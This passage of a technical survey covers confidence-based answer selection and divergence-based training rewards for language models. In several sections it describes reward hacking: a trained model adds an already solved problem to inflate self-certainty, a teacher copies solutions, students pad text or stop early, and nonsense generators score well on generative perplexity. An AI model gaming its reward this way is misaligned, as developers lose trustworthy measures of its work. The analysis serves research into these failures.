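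One of Kang and colleagues' examples asks for the cost of 16 glasses when each glass is 5 dollars but every second one is sold at 60% of that price. A response that prices eight glasses at 5 dollars each and eight at 3 dollars each gets the correct total of 64 dollars and has a self-certainty of 17.81. Another response cuts the price by a further 40% with every glass, gets 12.50 dollars, and has a self-certainty of 17.13. The correct response scores higher, but neither score is meaningful by itself, because self-certainty has no upper limit and is not a probability of being correct. Its scale also varies, with averages of 55 to 62 in a later experiment on a different model, so a threshold chosen for one model is useless for another.

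### Perplexity, entropy and Gini scores

To find the best confidence score, Kang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each question in LiveBench-Math, a test released after the model. They then ran best-of-N with each score on the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses. The scores included perplexity and entropy, where low values count as confident. They also included a Gini score, the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.52 for the four-token prediction above. From 16 responses upward, the scores that use the whole distribution generally did better than perplexity. Self-certainty was the only score whose results still improved at 32 and 64 responses.

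Response length may explain the difference. All the other scores tended to rise with length, while self-certainty stayed roughly level. A large pool is more likely to contain a very long response, which a length-biased score would favor.

Perplexity had a further weakness on Level 4 problems from the MATH set, again with 64 responses each. It did not clearly separate correct responses from incorrect ones, and it scored responses with no answer as especially confident. Many of those had fallen into repetition, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty gave them low scores, and its average was higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones, though the two groups overlapped. The best-of-N comparison avoided perplexity's problem with unanswered responses by removing them beforehand, but an unattended filter would still be exposed to it.

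Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform distribution with the token frequencies in the model's own responses to MATH training problems. With 64 samples, accuracy on MATH was about the same (56.8% versus 56.5%), but on GSM8K it fell from 88.6% to 86.4%. They kept the uniform distribution, which does not depend on the subject of the text.

### Combining self-certainty with a vote

Picking the response with the highest self-certainty was clearly better than taking a single response, but worse than a majority vote. A few wrong responses with very high scores are enough to spoil best-of-N, as they did with the trained classifier of Montgomery and colleagues. Kang and colleagues therefore used self-certainty only to rank the responses and let each one cast

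$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its answer, where r is its rank and p sets how much rank counts. They call this Borda voting, after an older method of counting ranked preferences. Suppose six responses, from most to least confident, answer A, B, B, C, C, C. Best-of-N returns A and a majority vote returns C. With p = 1, the responses cast 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, which gives A 6, B 9 and C 6, so B wins. With p = 0 every response has one vote and the method becomes a majority vote. With p = 3, A wins with 216 votes to 189 for B, and as p grows further the method turns into best-of-N.

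The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the results for the smaller and the larger number of samples. Greedy decoding produces one response by always choosing the most likely token. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of a piece of Python code.

| Method | LiveBench-Math (8 / 32) | GSM8K (8 / 64) | MATH (8 / 64) | CRUXEval-O (8 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
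| Greedy decoding | 12.2 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| First response with an answer | 17.7 / 17.7 | 82.1 / 82.1 | 49.1 / 49.1 | 42.9 / 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 20.9 / 22.0 | 87.3 / 88.9 | 54.6 / 56.7 | 45.4 / 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 22.5 / 26.3 | 89.4 / 91.0 | 58.6 / 63.4 | 47.6 / 50.4 |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 0.3 | 23.7 / 26.5 | 89.6 / 91.1 | 59.0 / 63.6 | 47.9 / 50.4 |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 1.2 | 23.2 / 26.7 | 89.5 / 91.0 | 58.9 / 64.1 | 47.9 / 50.9 |
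| Rank-weighted vote, p = 2.0 | 22.5 / 26.4 | 89.1 / 90.9 | 57.9 / 60.0 | 47.3 / 51.2 |

Averaged over all eight columns, the rank-weighted vote scored 0.36 points higher than the majority vote with p = 1.2 and about half a point lower with p = 2.0. So most of the benefit comes from the vote, and the ranking adds a little if p is well chosen. The best p rose with the number of samples. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more.

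Ranks are used because the raw self-certainty scores did not improve much on a majority vote. On MATH with 64 samples, weighting each vote by its self-certainty gave 63.5%, almost the same as a majority vote. Averaging the scores for each answer gave only 32.9%, because an answer that appeared once with a high score could beat one that appeared thirty times.

The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long reasoning, in a single trial on Level 3 of MATH. With 64 samples, self-certainty reached 84.1%, a majority vote 87.6% and the rank-weighted vote 88.1%. The case for self-certainty is stronger in tasks where responses rarely match and a vote is impossible. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, selecting by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models Kang and colleagues tried, though a perfect selector would have done far better.

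An outside comparison found even smaller differences between the methods. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) used both confidence methods as baselines for its own search technique, on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. With eight samples on GSM8K, a majority vote scored 31.6%, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exams, self-certainty scored lowest at 14.7%, compared with 16.2% and 16.8% for the other two. Lowering the majority vote's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes the model pick likely tokens more often, raised its GSM8K score to 41.3%, a much larger gain than either confidence method produced.

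### DeepConf

Average confidence over a long text can hide a bad stretch. Suppose a model's confidence is 17 throughout a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, except for 2,048 tokens in the middle where it drops to 12. The average is still about 16.5. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method designed to detect such stretches and, if possible, stop the chain when one occurs.

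DeepConf starts from the k most likely tokens at each position and takes their average negative log-probability:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

A high value means the model is confident, because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other top-k tokens have very small probabilities, and their large negative logarithms dominate the average. If k covers the whole vocabulary, the measure equals self-certainty plus the constant log V. For the four-token prediction it is 1.82, and subtracting log 4 gives back 0.43. With a smaller k, the average leaves out the many tokens that the model has practically ruled out.

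The program then averages this confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by the lowest average, which is 12 in the example above. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence often drops where a model repeatedly writes words such as "wait" and "however", and that errors tend to follow. They also tested the average of the lowest 10% of windows and, because long reasoning often deteriorates toward the end, the average over only the last 2,048 tokens.

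A system can use these scores in two ways. If all the chains already exist, it keeps the most confident 10% or 90% and lets them vote, weighting each vote by confidence. Otherwise it can apply a threshold while the model is writing:

1. The model writes 16 complete chains for the problem.
2. The scores of these chains set the threshold. The strict version puts it at their 90th percentile and the cautious version at their 10th.
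3. The model starts further chains, and the program stops any chain as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. Stopped chains get no vote.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight or the number of chains reaches a limit, such as 512.

Since each problem gets its own threshold from the same model, the shifting scale of the score does no harm.

Fu and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on math competitions. They drew 512 chains at a time from a pool of 4,096 per problem and averaged over 64 draws. These results use confidence over the last 2,048 tokens to choose which finished chains may vote:

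| Model and competition | Majority vote | Keep 90% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting votes by average confidence, without dropping any chains, changed accuracy by less than half a point in every test. The large changes came from discarding nine chains in ten, which raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to models that are confident in wrong answers. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% corresponds to less than one problem. The gain of 14 points on HMMT, about four problems, is harder to explain by chance.

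When DeepConf applied the threshold during writing, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote among 512 chains. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it cut token use from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. The cautious version saved 19% to 59%, with accuracy almost unchanged. Some of these savings come from stopping sampling when the answers agree, rather than from confidence in a chain. A plain majority vote could also stop early this way, but the baseline always ran all 512 chains.

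### The chain-length audit

Shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct, as several earlier studies found. Wrong chains may be longer because the model keeps rechecking and retrying after a mistake, or because the problem was hard for it. A confidence score that is lower for long chains would therefore correlate with correctness even if it only measured length.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this on 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model generated 16 chains for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa computed AUROC by comparing only chains for the same problem, so telling easy problems from hard ones does not raise a score's AUROC.

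| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other chains for the same problem, and kept only the part of the score that the line didn't explain. That part was no better than guessing. Counting tokens did better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K.

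Part of the cause is that the score is a minimum. A longer chain has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost cancel this effect if confidence varied independently from one token to the next, but it drifts slowly, so whole windows can be low by chance. Mallappa tested this within single chains on MATH500. Between token 2,048 and token 6,144, the lowest window average so far fell by 0.74, but it fell by only 0.15 when the same confidence values were put in random order. On GSM8K, three quarters of the chains with an answer were shorter than one window, so their score was just their average confidence, which also fell with length.

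Confidence dropped sharply at words like "Wait", much as Fu and colleagues had described, and recovered within about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect chains, though incorrect chains contained such words slightly more often, at 6.7 per thousand tokens versus 5.8 on MATH500. Windows shorter than DeepConf's worked better on that test, with an AUROC of up to 0.684, still below the result for length.

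Using confidence to stop chains early had no advantage over sampling fewer chains. On MATH500, with half the compute needed for all 16 chains, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

The audit's results on one small model show that DeepConf's score can be mostly a measure of length, and that tests of such a score need length as a baseline. They don't establish that DeepConf's gains on larger models are illusory. The audit left little room for gains, because a majority vote already solved 92.0% of the MATH500 problems and only 92.5% had at least one correct chain. Only 31 of the problems had both correct and incorrect answers, so the AUROC with length removed could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61. The chains were also much shorter, averaging 3,761 tokens on MATH500, compared with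 about 26,000 for DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2025, as calculated from Fu and colleagues' token counts. Longer chains have more windows, which could make the score depend more on length, but they also leave more room for a local breakdown that the lowest window would catch. Removing length from the larger models' scores would settle the question.

The audit also did not test self-certainty. The closest measure it did test, average confidence over the 20 most likely tokens, fell to chance too once the audit controlled for length. Self-certainty uses the whole vocabulary, and Kang and colleagues found that it hardly varied with response length. But they pooled responses to different questions, and their model doesn't write long reasoning chains. Nobody has yet shown that self-certainty hardly varies with length in chains like those in the audit.

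Confident chains can have worse reasoning even when their answers are better. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 chains per problem from nine models and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning out of 100. They scored confidence as the average probability of each chain's least likely tokens. Narrowing the selection from the most confident half of the chains to the most confident tenth raised the grade of one DeepSeek model from 72.2 to 79.9 but lowered that of Phi-4-Reasoning from 81.5 to 69.7. Yet 79.3% of Phi-4-Reasoning's answers in that top tenth were correct, the highest share of any model. Filtering by confidence may therefore select better reasoning from one model and worse reasoning from another.

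### Self-certainty as a training reward

If confident answers are more often correct, training a model to be more confident might make it more accurate. The three inventors of self-certainty tried this with two colleagues. In Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, self-certainty is the only reward and the training needs no correct answers. The model writes several responses to a problem, and GRPO compares their scores $u_i$:

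$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If four responses have self-certainty scores of 17, 18, 19 and 20, the last two become more likely, whether or not they are correct. KL divergence is used here both to score the responses and, in a separate penalty, to keep the model close to its starting point.

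Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared self-certainty with two other rewards, one for matching the known answer and one for matching the most common answer among the samples.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
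| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came within a few points of answer-based rewards in math and beat them on the two code tests, which were unlike anything in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole response teaches the model to write out its reasoning more fully. The KL penalty mattered for this result, because without it the score on LiveCodeBench was only 8.1%.

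They also found that the training could fail. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the self-certainty scores, the model being trained began, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to its responses. This easy extra text raised the score, although Kang and colleagues had argued that a model could not raise its self-certainty with long, empty reasoning. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in these runs. A 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed at the start of training until they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses.

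Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on the same 7,500 problems for longer and got less encouraging results. These are the MATH500 scores with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
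| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Even the early gain of Qwen2.5-3B was mostly a matter of format. Before training, it gave the right answer to 291 problems, but 31 of those answers were not in the required form. After 20 steps it was right on 289, all but one in the required form. After 40 steps it was right on only 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but by its own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

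The mathematics of the reward helps explain the decline. *No Free Lunch* shows that, in a simplified model, raising self-certainty changes each token's logit in proportion to p − 1/V. In the four-token example, the top token gets a push of +0.45 and each of the others −0.15. Likely tokens become more likely at every step, whether or not they are right, and entropy falls. Words such as "but" and "wait" often come at points of high entropy, and with Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps. At first this stops the model from endlessly rechecking a finished answer, but later the model settles on its first idea, even a wrong one. Instruction-trained models started with low entropy and had little to gain. The math-trained model kept improving, perhaps because its first ideas were more often right.

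Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its peak through two passes over the data, but *No Free Lunch* reports that it declined within the first pass with the same penalty weight. The two experiments used different training software and slightly different numbers of samples, so the method seems to be sensitive to its settings.

The most extreme case comes from a later replication, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In another of their comparisons, accuracy fell only from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%. One response from late in training went through the divisors of 284 repeatedly but left out 142, even though it had earlier calculated 284/2 = 142. Its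 self-certainty was higher than that of the response from the best stage of training.

The remedy makes the reward harder to earn. The program sorts each response's confidence values from high to low, then averages them in ten windows along the list. One response beats another only if it is ahead in at least eight windows, and it gets a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Short responses don't count, and the model learns nothing from a problem where every response gets the same reward.

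Lu and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy over 12 benchmarks from 24.0% before training to 39.2% at the end. Intuitor reached 34.5% at its best point, and GRPO with known answers reached 36.1%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues' method reached 26.2%, behind the 27.1% of a method that rewards agreement with the majority answer. Both models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct.

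## Reinforcement-Learned Teachers: divergence between two models as a reward

Self-certainty compares a model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which contains no knowledge of the subject. If a second model's predictions replace the uniform distribution, the divergence can show whether a text makes sense to a reader who knows less than its writer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) at Sakana AI based a training reward on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. A teacher model is given a problem and its solution and writes an explanation, and a student model's probabilities help determine the teacher's reward.

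### From solving problems to explaining them

Developers often train a small model on the written reasoning of a larger one, which is a form of distillation. The larger model has usually learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Cetin and colleagues object that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and that a model that solves problems well may explain them badly. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher (RLT) is given the solution at the start and only has to explain how the question leads to it.

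Training repeats four steps:

1. The teacher reads a question and its solution and writes 64 explanations.
2. A program places each explanation between the question and the solution, in the format the student normally uses for its own reasoning.
3. The student processes this text without generating anything, and the program records the student's token probabilities.
4. The program computes a reward for each explanation, and GRPO makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

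The student's weights stay fixed throughout.

### The two terms of the reward

The solution term measures how well the student predicts the solution s after reading the question q and the explanation t:

$$r^{\mathrm{SS}} = \mathrm{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}.$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the student, and the average and minimum run over the solution's tokens. A high value is good. The average is the negative logarithm of the solution's perplexity, so it rises as the explanation makes the solution more predictable.

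The KL term compares the two models over the explanation's own tokens, and a low value is good:

$$r^{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathrm{avg}\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\}.$$

The teacher $\pi_\theta$ predicts each token with the solution in view. The student sees only the question and the explanation so far. The full reward is

$$r^{\mathrm{RLT}} = r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{KL}},$$

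with λ = 3 and α = 0.01.

Suppose that at one position there are only two possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

The teacher is given the conclusion the explanation must reach, so it assigns a high probability to a word that is unlikely under the student. The student could not have predicted this step. If the student's probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be only about 0.04.

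Without the KL term, the teacher could get a high reward by copying the solution into the explanation. Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context, so the student would predict the solution almost perfectly. But a student trained on such explanations would learn nothing about solving other problems. The KL term penalizes copying because a student given only the question would assign low probability to solution details that the preceding reasoning doesn't lead to.

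The minimum and maximum address a weakness of averages that also affects perplexity, which is that many easy tokens can hide a hard one. Suppose an explanation has 100 tokens, one with a divergence of 1.76 and the rest with 0.01. The average is 0.0275. Adding 900 easy tokens lowers it to 0.0118 without making the hard step any easier. The maximum stays at 1.76 and contributes 0.0176 to the penalty in both cases, so the padding cuts the total by 35%, compared with 57% for the average alone. Padding still lowers the penalty, but the teacher can reduce the part that comes from the maximum only by making the hardest step easier to follow. In the solution term, the minimum likewise keeps a single badly predicted token from being hidden by the average.

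Cetin and colleagues chose λ and α so that the components started at about the same size, and found that small changes to these values had little effect on the ranking of explanations. A separate KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, keeps the teacher close to a reference version of itself.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a reward with the same two parts from variational inference, a method for approximating distributions that are hard to compute directly. The reward is the log-probability of reaching a correct answer minus the log-ratio of the explanation's probabilities with and without the answer in view. The derivation gives a theoretical reason for combining the two parts, but not for a weight of 3 or for the minimum and maximum.

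### Results with a 7-billion-parameter teacher

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained for 125 steps on just under 17,000 math and coding problems. It then wrote explanations for the same problems, and Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned new students on those explanations without post-processing. They mainly compared this with a pipeline from Bespoke Labs, which used the same questions with reasoning from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, tidied up by another model.

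The table shows the students' accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student and source of explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B, DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B, RLT | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32B, none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
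| 32B, RLT | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

These leads are small. Each student answered the 30 AIME problems once, and the AIME difference at both sizes is a single problem. Because the average weights the three tests equally, that problem accounts for more than a third of the lead at 7B and nearly two thirds at 32B. With only 1,000 training problems, the leads were larger: 47.4 to 42.4 for the 7B student and 71.4 to 65.6 for the 32B student. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B student trained on R1's reasoning scored slightly higher, 36.1% to 34.6%.

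Still, matching R1 is notable for so small a teacher. A teacher of the same size that learned to solve problems in the usual way did much worse. Students that started from its explanations and then went through their own reinforcement learning averaged 38.6%, or 43.9% if GPT-4.1 mini first cleaned up the explanations, compared with 50.5% for students that started from RLT explanations. However, the RLT was not wholly independent of R1, because it learned its explanation format from examples in the Bespoke data.

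Another experiment is closer to filtering. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem, and Cetin and colleagues ranked them by reward. They put the top-ranked explanations in one dataset, the second-ranked ones in another, and so on, then trained a student on each of the 16 datasets. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's accuracy was over 0.89. The top-ranked dataset gave 90% of the improvement that the R1 pipeline did. Selecting by reward therefore worked well over thousands of explanations, but the correlation does not show how reliably the reward grades a single explanation, because each student's accuracy reflects a whole dataset.

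### Removing parts of the reward

An appendix reports tests of the parts of the reward, in which new teachers were trained with λ or α set to zero. The results are for 7B students.

| Teacher's reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.5% |
| No minimum or maximum | 47.4% |
| No KL term | 34.1% |

Without the KL term, the student performed worse than it had before any training (39.2%). The teacher had learned to copy the solution, and for a coding problem about how many sheets of paper it takes to print N pages double-sided, its "explanation" was the finished solution, including the code.

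Without the minimum and maximum terms in the reward, the teacher wrote almost twice as much as R1's tidied reasoning, compared with 39% more under the full reward. On the printing problem, the teacher without these terms kept rechecking the same formula with different values of N. Accuracy fell modestly, and the student still did better than the one trained on R1's reasoning, so the KL term is the more important safeguard.

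### The teacher as grader

On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities grade each token $y_t$:

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The reward is positive if the teacher $\pi_T$ assigns the token a higher probability than the student $\pi_S$ does. Its expected value at each position is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$. As in the RLT reward, the first argument of the divergence is the model that generates the text, but here that model is the student.

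Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* argues for the method, citing a result from the Qwen team in which a model reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The article calls the reward "unhackable", meaning that a low divergence always corresponds to behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability.

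But text can be wrong even when the teacher gives it a high probability. In one of the article's examples, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan has the answer zero, because the ice melts. The student treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher solves the problem correctly on its own, and its probabilities penalize the phrases that lead to the student's error, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the preceding text.

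### Repetitive text with a high reward

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) later found much worse cases in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. Before any training, they sorted a student's responses into ten groups by average reward. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the groups with higher rewards had shorter responses and more correct answers. But with a Qwen3-4B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, the highest-scoring responses were almost never correct and were longer and more repetitive than the rest, so a filter that kept the top group would have kept some of the worst text.

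Training then made such text common. After distillation from Qwen3-4B, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but that of the student distilled from the JustRL teacher rose from 20.9% to 37.1%.

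A teacher that rarely writes repetitive text can still assign it high probability. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), the teacher continued student responses in which at least 30% of the tokens were repetitive, and it kept the repetition going in 93% of cases. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) calls this "spurious agreement", meaning that the two models make similar predictions at each token of a bad text. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that most tokens in a student's text get a negative reward. A long loop on which the models agree gets rewards near zero, so it could easily score higher than a genuine attempt at the problem.

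Cui and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring responses that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already trained on worked examples raised it to 16.4%. The teacher was the same in both cases, so its usefulness as a grader depended heavily on the texts it graded.

### Rewards that depend on length or on the choice of teacher

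*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes two ways a student can also exploit the average without repeating itself. It can pad a wrong solution with filler, which pulls its negative average toward zero, just as padding dilutes the average in the RLT's KL term. It can also write a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem", and stop before the difficult part. In the paper's experiments, the average reward rose in both cases while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme token rewards, with a cut-off or a logarithmic scale, prevented these failures.

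A comparison of four teachers shows that a more capable model can be a worse grader. A teacher's informativeness is its average reward for correct responses minus its average reward for incorrect ones. For the best problem solver, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this difference was negative throughout training, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. For a GRPO-trained teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference started negative but later rose above zero, and this teacher produced the best student. A developer with some labeled responses could run this check before using any divergence score as a filter.

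### Where both models find the text unlikely

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different log-ratio. It compares a small teacher after reinforcement learning with the same teacher before it, and rewards a larger student for the tokens that the training made more likely. This raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024. Reward and validation accuracy rose together for some combinations of teacher and student, but for others the runs with higher rewards were less accurate.

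Part of the problem is that a ratio doesn't show how small its two probabilities are. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 give a log-ratio of 4.6, and so do 0.0001 and 0.000001. In the second case, both models assign the token almost no probability, and the difference may be noise. Feng and colleagues suspect that this happens late in long responses, where the text no longer resembles anything the small teacher would write. Training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the rewarded direction than training on 2,000 tokens, but average AIME accuracy was lower, at 45.6% versus 48.8%.

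A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point, where the ratio is more reliable. The penalty grows when the average reward is positive and shrinks when the average is negative, so the student cannot optimize for high reward alone.

### Sampled estimates below zero

A KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate from a single sampled token can be. In the earlier two-token example, the writer picks its preferred token 90% of the time, and the log-ratio, with the writer's probability on top, is 2.20. The other 10% of the time, it is −2.20. The next table compares this estimate, known as k1, with three alternatives that can't go below zero.

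| Estimate | Likely token (90%) | Unlikely token (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, the plain log-ratio | 2.20 | −2.20 | 1.76 |
| k1 with negatives set to 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Absolute value of k1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| k3 = k1 + exp(−k1) − 1 | 1.31 | 5.80 | 1.76 |

The plain log-ratio and k3 both have the correct expected value. The other two overstate the divergence.

In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on visual tasks, including a card game in which the player combines numbers to make 24. They merged earlier versions of the agent into a teacher and subtracted the estimated divergence from the reward, so a negative estimate became a bonus. With k1, the estimates grew increasingly negative and drove the agent away from the teacher. All the non-negative versions led to improvement, and setting negative estimates to zero worked best, despite its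 bias.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) still uses the plain log-ratio as a reward, and notes that maximizing its expected value is equivalent to minimizing the token-level divergence. But individual rewards can cause problems in training. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) found that most tokens have rewards near zero, while a few very negative rewards can dominate training and suppress plausible lines of reasoning. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found in a small simulation that the rewards also become unstable where the teacher's predictions are spread over many tokens.

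### Using the RLT reward as a filter

Computing the KL term exactly requires the full next-token distributions of two models with the same vocabulary. A sampled estimate requires only the probabilities the models assign to the tokens in the text, but it is noisier. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* reports that this estimate also becomes distorted if the models split text into tokens differently. Developers can't compute either version if their provider returns only text.

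The RLT reward also needs a known solution in the prompt, which is available when preparing training data but not when answering new questions. The reward has no established threshold either. GRPO and the ranking experiment both compared explanations of the same problem, and Cetin and colleagues did not test whether one threshold would work across problems.

The reward still measures whether a student can follow a text, not whether the text is true. If the supplied solution is wrong, an easy-to-follow explanation that leads to it will score well. A correct explanation may depend on an insight the student would never have expected, like the step with a divergence of 1.76. A strict limit on the maximum divergence would reject that explanation and could accept the false one.

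## Generative perplexity: incoherent text with a good score

Researchers also use a second model's probabilities to compare models that write with no prompt and no correct answer. They do this most often with diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability of a finished text is a sum over every sequence of refinements that could produce it, which has too many terms to compute. Researchers therefore compute the perplexity of the model's output under a fixed scoring model, usually OpenAI's GPT-2 Large from 2019. This score is called generative perplexity, and lower is better. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built simple programs that write nonsense and score as well as trained models.

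### Entropy plus KL divergence

Let G(x) be the probability that the generator writes the text x, and R(x) the probability that the scoring model assigns to it. The average negative log-probability of the generator's output is

$$\sum_x G(x)\big[-\log R(x)\big].$$

Because $-\log R(x)$ equals $-\log G(x) + \log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$, the sum splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, as it does for single tokens:

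$$-\sum_x G(x)\log G(x) + \sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)} = H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R).$$

The entropy of the output is high when the generator writes many different texts. Dividing by the number of tokens L and taking the exponential gives the generative perplexity:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)}{L}\right).$$

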